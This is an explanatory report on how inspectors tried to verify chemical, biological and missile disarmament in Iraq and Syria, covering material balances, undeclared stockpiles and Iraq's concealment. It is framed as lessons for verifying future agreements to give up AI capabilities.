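# Iraq's unprovable disarmament, Syria's incomplete chemical declaration, and their lessons for verifying AI agreements

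## What must a government prove when it says it has given up its weapons?

Disarmament verification means checking from outside whether a state has given up the weapons it promised to give up. It failed in both Iraq and Syria. Iraq had destroyed almost all of its banned weapons by the mid-1990s but could not prove it, and in 2003 a US-led coalition invaded, giving those weapons as its main reason. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical arms, in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Many governments then treated its arsenal as gone, but Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. In May 2026, after Bashar al-Assad's fall, inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets that his government had never declared.

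Few believed Iraq even though it had disarmed, while many believed Syria even though it had kept part of its arsenal. If a country or company agreed to give up some AI capability, outsiders would likewise have to decide whether to believe it had done so when it held most of the evidence.

### Accurate and complete

Verification starts from a declaration, a state's formal list of its weapons, materials and sites. A declaration is accurate if what it lists is true, and complete if it omits nothing it should list.

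A government with three chemical depots might declare only two, giving the correct address and number of shells for each. Its declaration would be accurate but incomplete. Inspectors could visit both depots, count the shells, sample the contents and confirm every entry without learning anything about the third depot.

Inspectors can finish checking whether a declaration is accurate, because the list is finite. To prove it complete, they would have to show that no other warehouse, barracks or farm in the country holds anything that should have been listed. A single find would disprove that, while searches that turn up nothing make it more likely but never quite prove it. Syria's former government declared 26 locations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, has information that over 100 more may have been involved in the chemical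 weapons programme, according to its monthly report to members, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

Nuclear inspectors make the same distinction, between correctness and completeness. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into bombs, long concentrated on the facilities that states had declared. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* says the discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear work in 1991 made the flaw in this approach evident. Over the next two years, the agency's governing bodies reaffirmed that its inspectors had the right and the duty to look for undeclared material. According to the IAEA, it had always had the right to look, but the system it ran until the early 1990s had little ability to test whether a declaration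 was complete.

Inspectors can't search a whole country, so they have to check indirectly whether a government has declared everything. According to the Project on Defense Alternatives, a think tank that reviewed the Iraq inspections, inspectors built up a history of two decades of Iraqi weapons work from documents, interviews and defectors' reports. They checked it against physical evidence as far as they could and oversaw the destruction of whatever banned items remained. If the accounts of a factory's output, the shells it filled and the units that received them are consistent, there is less room for a hidden arsenal. If they are inconsistent, weapons may be unaccounted for, or the records may simply be incomplete.

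Even when verification goes well, some questions remain. The IAEA said that by December 1998 it had no key nuclear disarmament issues outstanding with Iraq. Yet in the same statement, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the agency listed remaining questions about weapons design, centrifuges and foreign help, and noted that it lacked evidence that Iraq had abandoned the programme for good.

Confirming the items on a government's list of weapons does not show that the list is complete. For a time, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), the first body to inspect Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, treated a confirmed list as a complete one. In its last full report, in January 1999, UNSCOM told the Security Council that it had had to revise earlier favourable conclusions because it had generally reached them by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. It had since focused on obtaining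 documents and physical evidence and investigating how Iraq had concealed things.

Declarations also change. Iraq submitted more than one that it called "full, final and complete". In an assessment in the Acronym Institute's collection, UN inspectors judged the biological part of Iraq's December 2002 declaration to be essentially a reorganised version of one from September 1997. Syria had amended its declaration 20 times by October 2024, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group. Amendments are hard to interpret as evidence because a state that corrects its list is cooperating but also admitting that the previous list was wrong.

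### The material balance

With chemicals and shells, inspectors can also do sums. A material balance is an account that sets what a state made or imported against what it used, destroyed or still holds. Whatever is left over is unaccounted for:

unaccounted for = (made + imported) − (used + destroyed + still held)

Suppose a state made 100 tonnes of a chemical agent and imported none. It used 60 tonnes in a war, destroyed 30 while inspectors watched, and says it has nothing left. That leaves 10 tonnes without an explanation. There are plenty of innocent ones:

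- The plant never made 100 tonnes, because its managers inflated their figures to meet a target.
- The army fired 70 tonnes and logged 60.
- Ten tonnes leaked, decayed or burned in an air raid, and nobody wrote it down.
- The state destroyed the ten tonnes itself, with no inspectors present, and kept no record.

There are guilty ones too:

- The ten tonnes are in a bunker.
- The state sent them to an ally for safe keeping.
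- The army used them in an attack that the government denies.
- A military unit held them back, perhaps without telling the ministry that wrote the declaration.

The subtraction gives 10 in each of these cases. Inspectors can use the result to decide where to ask questions, but they need other evidence to choose between the answers.

The figures in this calculation are estimates. If the production figure is accurate to within 5 tonnes and the wartime use figure to within 6, the true remainder could be anywhere from zero to 21 tonnes. The gap may come entirely from bad bookkeeping, or the state may be hiding twice what the account suggests.

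A state's accounts can balance even if it has kept some weapons, because the starting figure may be its own. UNSCOM based its chemical accounting on Iraq's declarations of what it held between 1982 and 1991, according to the copy credited to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. If the imaginary state had declared 90 tonnes of production instead of 100, the other ten tonnes would not have appeared in the accounts, and the books would have balanced. Inspectors therefore want the starting figure from someone other than the state, such as the foreign firms that sold it the ingredients.

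Unilateral destruction, meaning destruction by the owner without inspectors present, makes such an account especially hard to verify, even if the disarmament is real. In the invented case, if inspectors had not watched the 30 tonnes being destroyed, they would have had to list 40 tonnes as unaccounted for until they found other proof. Iraq destroyed large quantities of munitions and chemicals this way in the summer of 1991. UNMOVIC (2005), UNSCOM's successor, reviewed the case of one of those chemicals, the nerve agent VX, and concluded that the secret destruction had eliminated physical evidence essential for complete verification.

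### The inspectors and the weapons

Five bodies did most of the inspecting and searching in the two countries:

- UNSCOM covered Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes from 1991 to 1999.
- UNMOVIC, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, took over the same programmes from 1999, though Iraq did not let it in until November 2002.
- The IAEA dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme throughout.
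- The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team and not a UN one, searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion.
- The OPCW has dealt with Syria since 2013. Its Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors; its Executive Council and the Conference of the States Parties, where all members sit, take the decisions.

From 2014, the OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team worked on the gaps in Syria's declaration, and an Office of Special Missions took over this work in June 2025. A separate team, the Fact-Finding Mission, investigated whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons. The Investigation and Identification Team, which OPCW members called for in 2018, investigated who was responsible.

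UNSCOM and UNMOVIC had much broader powers in Iraq than the OPCW has in Syria. They worked under a Security Council mandate that followed a war, and could go anywhere at any time and inspect anything they thought relevant. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* judged this mandate unlikely to be a blueprint for later inspections. Inspectors are unlikely to get a stronger right of access, and even with it they still had to know where to go. The OPCW works under a treaty that Syria joined, which requires the state to make a declaration and the Secretariat to verify it. The OPCW's Director-General reminded members of this division of labour in a letter of November 2025, when a new Syrian government was trying to complete a declaration it had inherited.

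A few weapons come up again and again in both cases:

- Sarin is a nerve agent, a liquid that readily turns to vapour and can stop a person's breathing within minutes.
- VX is a thicker and more lasting nerve agent, deadly in very small amounts on the skin.
- Mustard, or sulphur mustard, blisters the skin, eyes and lungs, and injures many more people than it kills.
- Anthrax is a bacterial disease, and so a biological weapon; the spores last for decades and the infection is often fatal when people breathe them in.
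- Precursors are the chemicals from which manufacturers make a warfare agent, and many have ordinary industrial uses as well.

The Convention also counts unfilled munitions and other equipment for releasing chemical agents as "category three" chemical weapons (Al-Monitor, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*, 2026).

### False alarm and false reassurance

An outsider judging a claim of disarmament can make two errors. A false alarm is concluding that a party still has a capability it has given up, and false reassurance is concluding that it has given up a capability it has kept. The invasion of Iraq followed a false alarm. Governments that considered Syria's chemical arsenal gone after 2014 were falsely reassured. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* observes that the process begun in 2013 eased international pressure on Damascus without bringing full transparency.

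Neither case is quite that simple. Nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and UNSCOM had to take back findings in Iraq's favour, so the mistaken suspicion of 2003 followed earlier false reassurances. In Syria, inspectors confirmed the destruction of all *declared* weapons but never certified the declaration itself. From 2014 onwards they kept reporting that they could not call it complete, a caveat that was easy to leave out of later accounts.

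Not everybody agreed at the time which mistake was being made. The United Nations' *Over 100 Additional Sites May Be Linked to Syria’s Chemical-Weapons Programme* records that in March 2026 Russia's delegate complained to the Security Council that the OPCW's staff were still searching for parts of a programme "supposedly concealed by the former Government". Russia considered the open questions about Syria a false alarm, kept going for political reasons, but the undeclared bombs turned up two months later.

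Moving the threshold for accepting a declaration tends to reduce one error by increasing the other. With a limit of 5 tonnes, the state with 10 tonnes unaccounted for would fail even if it were honest and its clerks had just been careless. With a limit of 15, it would pass even if it had hidden all 10 tonnes in a bunker. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once.

The burden of proof determines which side must produce the evidence and which side loses if the evidence falls short. The Security Council put it on Iraq, which had destroyed much of the evidence it needed. Syria also had a duty to declare everything, but the consequences of failing to do so were far lighter. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 over its repeated use of poison gas, a sanction that, according to AP (2026), no member state had faced before. On paper, both governments had to prove that their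 declarations were accurate and complete. Since completeness can't be proved conclusively, in practice they had to satisfy other governments, which could choose how much evidence was enough.

### Chronology, 1991 to November 2026

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies dates Iraq's admission of secret destruction to March 1992. The OPCW gives the official dates for Syria up to May 2026. In the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, described the steps taken that summer. For the events of November 2026, this report relies on two state news agencies, citing SANA's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة* and TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

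| Date | Iraq | Syria |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | Security Council resolution 687 orders Iraq to disarm and provides for UNSCOM | |
| Summer 1991 | Iraq secretly destroys many of its weapons without inspectors | |
| March 1992 | Iraq admits the secret destruction | |
| August 1995 | Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defects to Jordan | |
| December 1998 | Inspectors leave; US and British air strikes follow | |
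| January 1999 | UNSCOM submits its last material balance | |
| December 1999 | The Security Council replaces UNSCOM with UNMOVIC | |
| 27 November 2002 | Inspections resume | |
| December 2002 | Iraq submits a new declaration | |
| March 2003 | A US-led coalition invades | |
| October 2004 | The Iraq Survey Group reports that it has found no stockpiles | |
| June 2007 | The Security Council ends UNMOVIC's mandate | |
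| 21 August 2013 | | A sarin attack kills many hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus |
| 14 September 2013 | | Syria accedes to the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| 27 September 2013 | | Security Council resolution 2118 requires Syria to give up its chemical weapons |
| 2014 | | The declared chemicals leave Syria; the OPCW starts to query the declaration |
| March 2017 | | Government forces attack Ltamenah with sarin and chlorine |
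| April 2017 | | A sarin attack hits Khan Shaykhun |
| February 2018 | | A chlorine attack hits Saraqib |
| July 2020 | | The OPCW's Executive Council gives Syria 90 days to complete its declaration |
| 21 April 2021 | | OPCW members suspend Syria's voting rights |
| December 2024 | | The Assad government falls |
| March 2025 | | OPCW teams begin visits to suspected sites |
| May 2026 | | Inspectors find dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets |
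| June 2026 | | Syria adds a production facility, a chemical and empty munitions to its declaration |
| 9 July 2026 | | The Executive Council restores Syria's rights |
| August 2026 | | The OPCW verifies the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first munitions since 2014 |
| October 2026 | | Syria says it has handed over more than 100,000 documents |
| November 2026 | | Inspectors identify more suspected weapons equipment; the OPCW, short of money, plans a pause in operations from 1 December |

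## How did Iraq destroy its weapons, and what could it not account for?

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the ceasefire terms gave Iraq only a few months to disarm. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq to declare within fifteen days the locations, amounts and types of its chemical and biological weapons, the factories and laboratories behind them, and every ballistic missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The UN had 45 days to draw up a plan for inspection and destruction, and Iraq was to hand everything over within 45 days of the plan's approval.

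Iraq had to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of its weapons, so it could not destroy them on its own. It had to give chemical and biological items to UNSCOM and destroy its missiles while inspectors watched. The IAEA was to take sole custody of any nuclear material usable in a bomb and remove it. Other countries could not buy Iraqi goods, above all oil, until the Council agreed that Iraq had done all of this.

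UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999) describes a three-step system in which Iraq disclosed what it had, inspectors verified the disclosure, and destruction followed under supervision. Supervision let inspectors count the shells and sample their contents before they were destroyed, so inspectors did not have to rely on Iraq's figures alone.

### The summer of 1991

In its first declarations, Iraq admitted to having chemical weapons and missiles but left much out, and it denied having any biological weapons programme. UNSCOM found that Iraq had decided immediately after the resolution to keep two-thirds of its operational force of banned missiles. Later figures are consistent with this finding, as inspectors watched the destruction of 48 imported missiles in early July 1991 while Iraq still held another 85.

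UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document that inspectors finished two weeks before the invasion, reports that Iraqi officials blocked inspectors at two sites that June and took away banned equipment, which the IAEA later recovered. The heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA went to Baghdad at the end of the month to demand assurances. Iraq later said that, within days, Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel ordered the destruction of weapons it had kept back. Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had taken over the country's military industries in 1987. Iraq said it had wanted to get rid of things that would complicate and prolong its dealings with UNSCOM.

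The Iraqis blew up and burned bombs and missiles, poured away chemical and biological agents, melted metal parts in foundries and threw others into rivers. Iraq said it had also destroyed most of the paperwork.

By the end of 1991, UNSCOM had destroyed the missiles that Iraq had declared and had concluded that Iraq had not declared them all. In March 1992, Iraq admitted that it had withheld a considerable amount of weaponry and said that it had destroyed all of this the previous summer. The admission was partly untrue. Iraq had earlier claimed to have lost several mobile missile launchers in its war with Iran. It now said that it had destroyed them in July 1991. In August 1997, after UNSCOM had shown that the July date was wrong, Iraq changed it to October 1991. In 1996, Iraq also admitted that it had left the most important missile-engine parts and tools out of the 1991 destruction. It had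 buried some of them at a site of the Special Republican Guard, an elite force, to keep them usable. It said that it had finally destroyed them in secret between March and May 1992, after it had told the UN about the earlier destruction.

UNSCOM and UNMOVIC gave figures for what Iraq surrendered and what it said it had destroyed alone:

| | Surrendered to inspectors | Destroyed by Iraq alone, by its own account |
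|---|---|---|
| Imported long-range missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Warheads for long-range missiles | 50 | 210 |
| 122 mm chemical rocket warheads | more than 14,000 | more than 26,000 |
| Bombs filled with biological agents | none | 157 |

According to UNMOVIC, UNSCOM also destroyed, or watched Iraq destroy, more than 2,000 filled bombs, some 10,000 empty ones, 596 tonnes of mustard agent, about 100 machines from the plant that made the bombs, and about 300 major pieces of equipment for making chemical agents. The biological production plants were destroyed in 1996. In *An Update on Inspection*, UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix (2003), told the Security Council that this work had eliminated more weapons of mass destruction than the Gulf War had.

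For the weapons in the right-hand column, inspectors had to rely on Iraq's word, some surviving papers and whatever they could dig up. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, which examined the country's part in the 2003 war, noted that UNSCOM could not account for about 16,000 unfilled chemical munitions and 550 filled with mustard agent, mainly because Iraq had destroyed weapons unilaterally.

### Four years of denying a biological programme

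Iraq later told UNSCOM that it had destroyed its biological weapons and agents in the summer of 1991, but had also decided to hide that the programme had ever existed. It converted Al Hakam, its main production plant, to civilian work and presented it as a civilian factory.

Inspectors had no declaration to check, so they looked at what Iraq had bought. Iraq could not show that it had used certain imported equipment and materials legitimately. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought them to make biological weapons. UNSCOM also presented its evidence to Iraq, which admitted on 1 July that it had made biological agents on a large scale but still denied putting them into weapons.

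Kamel defected to Jordan in early August. Iraq then conceded that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and deployed them for use in the Gulf War. It blamed Kamel for the concealment and gave UNSCOM boxes of documents from his chicken farm, Haidar Farm. The boxes held research papers, plans, photographs and videotapes from all the weapons programmes.

The papers also exposed more about Iraq's chemical programme. In March 1995 Iraq had submitted a new chemical declaration and officially stated that it was complete and that no further information was available. According to a UN inspection report reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, material obtained that August and September undermined the declaration. Iraq's figure for the nerve agent VX alone rose fifteenfold, from 0.26 tonnes in March 1995 to 3.9 tonnes in its later declarations.

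The boxes gave inspectors records to check Iraq's account against, and on some points the records supported it. They also showed that Iraq had been holding documents while saying it had none. UNSCOM noted that such claims had often proved false, either because inspectors found the papers or because Iraq changed its story and produced them. It believed that Iraq had handed over only selected categories of documents in 1995. For instance, the boxes contained detailed manuals and drawings for Iraq's long-range missiles but nothing on their final assembly. From then on, UNSCOM treated missing records as probably hidden, and if Iraq really had burned a file in 1991, it had no good way to show that.

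In August 1998 Iraq tried to shift the burden of proof, arguing that UNSCOM must either show that Iraq still held banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, saying that the Security Council had put the duty of disclosure on Iraq and that Iraq controlled the most important information. It warned that reversing the duties would make a serious error likely. In January 2003 Iraqi officials were still asking to be presumed innocent. Blix answered more cautiously that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none.

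By then four gaps dominated the argument.

### The 550 mustard shells

According to UNMOVIC, Iraq declared that it had filled about 70,000 artillery shells with chemical agents, chiefly mustard. It said it had fired more than 54,000 of them between 1984 and 1988 and had 13,500 left before the Gulf War. It reported that it had "lost" 550 mustard shells shortly after that war. It offered several explanations over the years, and in March 2003 an Iraqi commission attributed the discrepancy to approximate figures in the accounts.

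That explanation could well have been true. The missing shells came to less than one per cent of those Iraq had filled, and an army that fires tens of thousands of shells in a war can miscount by that much. But inspectors could not test it. Iraq had not provided full records of what it had bought, filled and fired, and the main foreign suppliers did not provide their figures when UNSCOM asked for them. Iraq had also bought large numbers of similar shells from the same firms for conventional use.

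Iraq argued that the missing shells did not matter because the mustard inside would have decayed long ago. In 1997 and 1998 inspectors recovered a dozen mustard shells at a former storage site, and UNSCOM found that the contents were still 94 to 97 per cent pure after seven years. UNMOVIC later found high-purity mustard in shells more than twelve years old. These tests disproved Iraq's argument and showed that any missing shells would still be dangerous, but they did not show whether the missing shells existed.

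### The 6,500 bombs in the air force document

For mustard as a whole, UNMOVIC's working document contains enough figures to draw up a material balance. Iraq declared that it had made 2,850 tonnes, used 2,070 and discarded 100 during production. It destroyed 596 tonnes under UNSCOM's supervision:

2,850 − (2,070 + 100 + 596) = 84 tonnes

UNMOVIC put the uncertainty at up to about 80 tonnes. A couple of tonnes would have been in the 550 shells, and about 70 tonnes in some 450 bombs that Iraq said had burned in an accidental fire.

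The largest figure in the brackets, the amount used in the war with Iran, came from Iraq. In July 1998 an UNSCOM inspector opened a safe at Iraqi air force headquarters and found a record of the bombs the air force had dropped in the war. The Iraqi officials escorting her took the document away, and Iraq kept it despite a Security Council demand. UNMOVIC eventually received it, and Blix described its contents to the Council in January 2003. It listed 13,000 chemical bombs dropped between 1983 and 1988, whereas Iraq had declared 19,500. The difference of about 6,500 bombs would have held around 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

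If the air force had dropped fewer bombs than Iraq claimed, more should have been left over in 1991. The document therefore cast doubt on every later figure in the account, and UNSCOM believed it invalidated the starting point of its chemical accounting. A remainder of about 80 tonnes of mustard could now be more than ten times as large.

Iraq replied that one of its officers had compiled the document in 1995 and that it left out bombs positioned at three airbases, because the bases had been occupied in 1991 and their records destroyed. UNMOVIC was still reviewing this explanation in March 2003 and had asked for the officer's name and whereabouts. Blix told the Council that, without evidence to the contrary, inspectors must assume that the quantities were unaccounted for.

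The figure of 6,500 extra bombs was the difference between two Iraqi accounts of a war that had ended in 1988, and nobody had seen the bombs themselves. Iraq had declared more than 200,000 filled and unfilled chemical and biological munitions over the life of the programme, according to the copy of UNSCOM's chemical appendix credited to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, so its clerks had many chances to make mistakes. Even if the bombs existed, some of their contents would have been useless. The 1,000 tonnes of agent were mostly mustard but included the nerve agents sarin and tabun, and UNMOVIC reported that Iraqi sarin typically fell below the army's own minimum purity within three to twelve months.

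### VX

Iraq eventually declared 3.9 tonnes of VX. It said it had made 2.4 tonnes in five trials between late 1987 and May 1988, and the other 1.5 tonnes from a precursor it had produced in April 1990. According to Iraq, both lots degraded quickly, and it disposed of them in 1988 and in the summer of 1991. It said the only weapons it had ever filled with VX were three bombs and a rocket, to test for corrosion and stability.

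Inspectors could confirm much of Iraq's account of events up to 1988. Documents supported what Iraq said about the trials, the approximate quantities and the three bombs. UNSCOM found chemicals that form when VX breaks down at the places where Iraq said it had dumped VX.

There were almost no records for 1990. Iraq said that it had destroyed them all and, as proof, gave UNSCOM handwritten notes of spoken orders to destroy any evidence of VX. It also produced four stock lists from December 1990 and January 1991, and argued that because none of them mentioned VX, there had been none left. UNMOVIC pointed out that the lists also omitted the 1.5 tonnes, which by Iraq's own account still existed at the time. The lists could therefore have omitted other batches too.

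In 1998 a laboratory working for UNSCOM found traces of VX breakdown products on fragments of destroyed missile warheads that inspectors had dug up. Iraq disputed the finding. In a second set of tests, one laboratory found a related chemical in a single sample. That chemical could also have come from a precursor or, some experts thought, from a detergent. Two other laboratories found no breakdown products of nerve agents. At a meeting that October, international experts concluded that the VX traces conflicted with Iraq's claim that it had never filled these warheads with chemical agents.

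Experts who met in February 1998 judged that Iraq had been capable of making as much as 50 to 100 tonnes of VX before January 1991, though of uncertain quality. Inspectors had no evidence that Iraq had made that much, but they could not rule it out because Iraq had not accounted for the precursors, some of which it said it had lost to bombing or bad storage.

UNMOVIC thought the quality of the 1990 batch mattered more than its quantity. VX made by the method Iraq had used on an industrial scale had to be used within about one to eight weeks. A longer method made purer VX, which Iraq might have been able to stabilise and store, but UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq had made significant quantities that way before the Gulf War. If UNMOVIC was right, Iraq was unlikely to have a large usable stock in 2003. UNMOVIC still could not rule out that Iraq had kept some VX capability, because Iraq had a history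 of hiding the programme.

### Anthrax

Iraq declared 8,445 litres of anthrax, all but 20 of them made at Al Hakam in 1990. It said that it had filled 50 bombs and five missile warheads with anthrax and destroyed them in July 1991, and that it had poured away the remaining 3,400 litres or so at Al Hakam that July and August.

An annual report from Al Hakam, which UNSCOM considered genuine, supported the production figure for 1990. Inspectors also found live anthrax at the disposal site and remains of bombs and warheads where Iraq had said they would be. But their samples indicated that at least seven warheads had contained anthrax, two more than Iraq had declared.

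Iraq might have produced more than 8,445 litres. According to UN News' *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council*, Blix said in December 2002 that there was not enough evidence to show that Iraq had stopped at about 8,500. UNSCOM had made two estimates of what Iraq could have produced. The fermenters, the vessels in which the bacteria multiply, could have yielded 22,000 to 39,000 litres. The growth medium (the nutrient they feed on) that Iraq could not account for would have been enough for 15,000 to 25,000 litres. Both estimates were upper limits, since a factory does not always run at full capacity and the missing nutrient may have spoiled.

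Iraq's declaration of December 2002 deepened the suspicion. In a 1999 document, Iraq had acknowledged importing some 650 kilograms of growth medium, which Blix said was enough to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Iraq resubmitted that document with the declaration, but without the table that listed this import and with the pages renumbered. Blix thought the omission looked deliberate. Iraq's foreign minister replied in a letter that Iraq had declared all its imports of growth medium, but Blix did not accept this statement as evidence.

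By March 2003 UNMOVIC had put together a case that Iraq had made about 7,000 litres more than it admitted:

- Inspectors had found traces of anthrax in equipment at a vaccine plant where Iraq said that it had never made any.
- A senior scientist from the plant said that its fermenters had been running in the first half of January 1991, though he could not say what they were making. Iraq had declared no anthrax production in 1991.
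- Together with those at Al Hakam, these fermenters could have produced about 7,000 litres in two weeks.
- That much anthrax would have used up about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, a growth medium. Iraq said that it had lost 167 kilograms, or that someone had stolen it.
- UNMOVIC had other information, which it called credible but did not describe in detail, that Iraq's total stock of biological agents had been 7,000 litres larger than declared.

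UNMOVIC also doubted Iraq's account of the destruction. Iraq had told its weapons plants to move all dangerous materials out before the war, and UNMOVIC had information that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had been stored away from Al Hakam. It seemed unlikely that anyone would have brought the anthrax back in July 1991, when staff were cleaning the plant in case inspectors arrived. UNMOVIC concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres, more than Iraq had ever admitted to making, had survived that summer and might still exist.

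Each step is reasonable, and the figures for the fermenters, the yeast extract and the stock agree well. But the last step depends on Iraqi officials having acted sensibly, and an Iraqi general quoted in the same document called the biological programme of those months "hasty, unplanned and badly conceived". People working that way might well have taken anthrax back to the plant, or poured it out somewhere else without recording where. UNMOVIC did allow that Iraq might have destroyed it later, and asked Iraq for proof if so.

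### What the dump sites could show

Inspectors did use physical evidence to account for nearly all of Iraq's imported long-range missiles. Iraq had imported 819, all from a single supplier as far as UNSCOM could tell, and the supplier gave inspectors its delivery records and the engines' serial numbers. When UNSCOM excavated the sites where Iraq said it had destroyed the last 85 missiles, it identified remnants of 83 engines. In November 1997, UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that they had accounted for 817 of the 819. This method worked because the starting figure had not come from Iraq, each missile had one engine, and enough of each engine survived an explosion for inspectors to recognise it.

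The destruction of the bombs was harder to verify. Iraq said that it had destroyed 157 bombs filled with biological agents at the Al Azzizziyah firing range. UNSCOM dug there in 1997 and found three intact bombs and fragments of about 20 others before the danger of unexploded munitions stopped the work. Iraq started digging again in February 2003, and by 3 March it had recovered eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments. Some pieces carried the black stripe Iraq had used to mark biological bombs, or traces of the epoxy lining it had used to prepare them, so biological bombs had plainly been destroyed at the range.

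UNMOVIC nevertheless thought that further digging was unlikely to resolve the matter. The bombs were R-400s, which Iraq had also made in a chemical version with an indistinguishable base plate, so counting plates could not show how many had been biological. The total number of R-400s was also uncertain. Iraq first declared 1,200 and later 1,550, and it had destroyed the list that matched serial numbers to contents. A photograph also showed biological R-400s at another airbase in October 1991, months after Iraq claimed to have destroyed them all. Each bomb needed a tail section with a parachute, which came from existing air force stocks, so UNSCOM tried to use an account of the tails to work out the largest number of bombs Iraq could have built. Iraq supplied the information in 1998, but inspections ended before UNSCOM had finished checking it.

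Iraq had also been trying to build its own missile engines, and it said that it had blown up many of the parts in the desert. When inspectors dug there and found far less than the inventory listed, Iraq said it had returned in 1992, dug up most of the missing parts and melted them. It presented 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes, but only 24 of them showed any sign of missile-engine parts, and the foundries had been melting other things at the same time. When the ingots did not account for all the missing parts, Iraq said it had thrown the rest into rivers. It had declared two tonnes dumped this way, and inspectors recovered 300 to 400 kilograms.

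By this stage UNSCOM had switched from counting parts to weighing metal. Weighing is a much weaker test, because ordinary scrap can make up the weight of a missing component. Iraq could not make its own turbopumps, which feed fuel into the engine. It had imported 35, and the ingots showed evidence of only three.

Liquid agents left no fragments to count. The live anthrax at Al Hakam and the VX breakdown products at the chemical dump supported Iraq's claim that it had poured agents away there. But a soil sample gives the concentration at only one spot. To calculate how many litres Iraq had poured out, scientists would also have needed to know how strong the agent was when it was dumped, how far it had spread, and how much had since died, decayed or washed away. In February 2003 Iraq proposed a method for measuring the VX it had discarded. UNMOVIC agreed to study the method but doubted that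 the margin of error would be acceptable.

Even an exact measurement of the anthrax Iraq destroyed would have supplied only one figure in the material balance. If scientists had proved that Iraq poured 3,400 litres into the soil at Al Hakam, they would have confirmed Iraq's figure for the destruction, but Iraq could still have had another 10,000 litres elsewhere, because nobody had established how much it had made.

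### Why the nuclear account was easier to settle

Iraq also concealed its nuclear programme at first, but the IAEA had settled its main questions about it by the time inspectors left in 1998. The IAEA (2003) told the Security Council that it had found no sign that Iraq had built a nuclear weapon, although Iraq had made significant progress towards one. The Arms Control Association noted that UNSCOM had a much harder time than the IAEA accounting for Iraq's past work.

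A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a state can get only by buying them or by running large, specialised plants. Inspectors therefore had a small number of things to find. The IAEA removed Iraq's bomb-usable material and oversaw the destruction of the infrastructure for making more. After that, a missing drawing or an untraced machine mattered less, because Iraq could not use it to make a weapon without starting again on a scale that would be hard to hide. The IAEA could therefore accept some unanswered questions about past research. It had to look again after four years without inspectors, but reported in 2003 that it had so far found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

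Removing the stock of biological weapons would have settled much less, because bacteria multiply and a small sample can replace a large quantity. Fermenters and growth medium also have ordinary uses in making vaccines and other products. UNSCOM could not draw up a material balance for the biological programme because it had no firm figures for what Iraq had made or destroyed. In March 2003 UNMOVIC judged that Iraq still had the fermenters, growth medium and seed stock to make anthrax, and saw nothing to prevent Iraq from producing at least as much as before 1991.

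## Why did Iraq not tell the inspectors everything?

Iraq could not have filled every gap in its account, because it had burned many of the records. But its officials also held back papers they still had, and denied programmes that had already ended. After the 2003 invasion, coalition forces captured many of the government's files, including Saddam's recordings of meetings with his advisers. Researchers could then compare what Iraqi leaders had told the UN with what they had told each other.

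*Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly 2025) draws on memoirs and on Saddam's recordings of his advisers. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes how the leadership struggled over what to reveal. Braut-Hegghammer has also collected the private papers of Iraqi scientists and UN inspectors. The Iraq Survey Group relied heavily on interviews with captured officials, and its report, *Regime Strategic Intent*, warns that many of them feared prosecution and blamed people who were dead or had fled. Saddam's advisers did not fear prosecution when he recorded them, but they may have been too frightened of him to say what they thought.

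### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq faced a cheater's dilemma, in which a past violator can expect punishment for confessing and also for continuing to deny. Iraq wanted the Security Council to lift the sanctions. Each new admission proved that an earlier declaration had been false, which made relief less likely, but the Council would not lift the sanctions while Iraq kept denying things either. There were four possible outcomes:

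| | The Council lifts sanctions | The Council keeps sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Iraq confesses** | Iraq can sell its oil, but the world knows what it did | Iraq has supplied new proof that it lied, and gained nothing |
| **Iraq denies** | Iraq can sell its oil and keeps its secrets | Iraq keeps some of its secrets, and inspectors go on looking for them |

In 1991 Iraq's leaders expected the inspections to last a few months, and hoped to keep their secrets and still get the sanctions lifted. In a lecture at the University of Oxford, Braut-Hegghammer said that Iraq's weapons scientists had recommended telling the inspectors everything, because nobody could hide programmes with thousands of employees. Hussein Kamel disagreed, and decided that Iraq would declare only what the outside world already knew.

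When inspectors caught Iraq moving nuclear equipment that summer, Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, offered Iraqi officials an excuse by suggesting they might have misread the resolution. They insisted that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme, but soon had to admit that it did.

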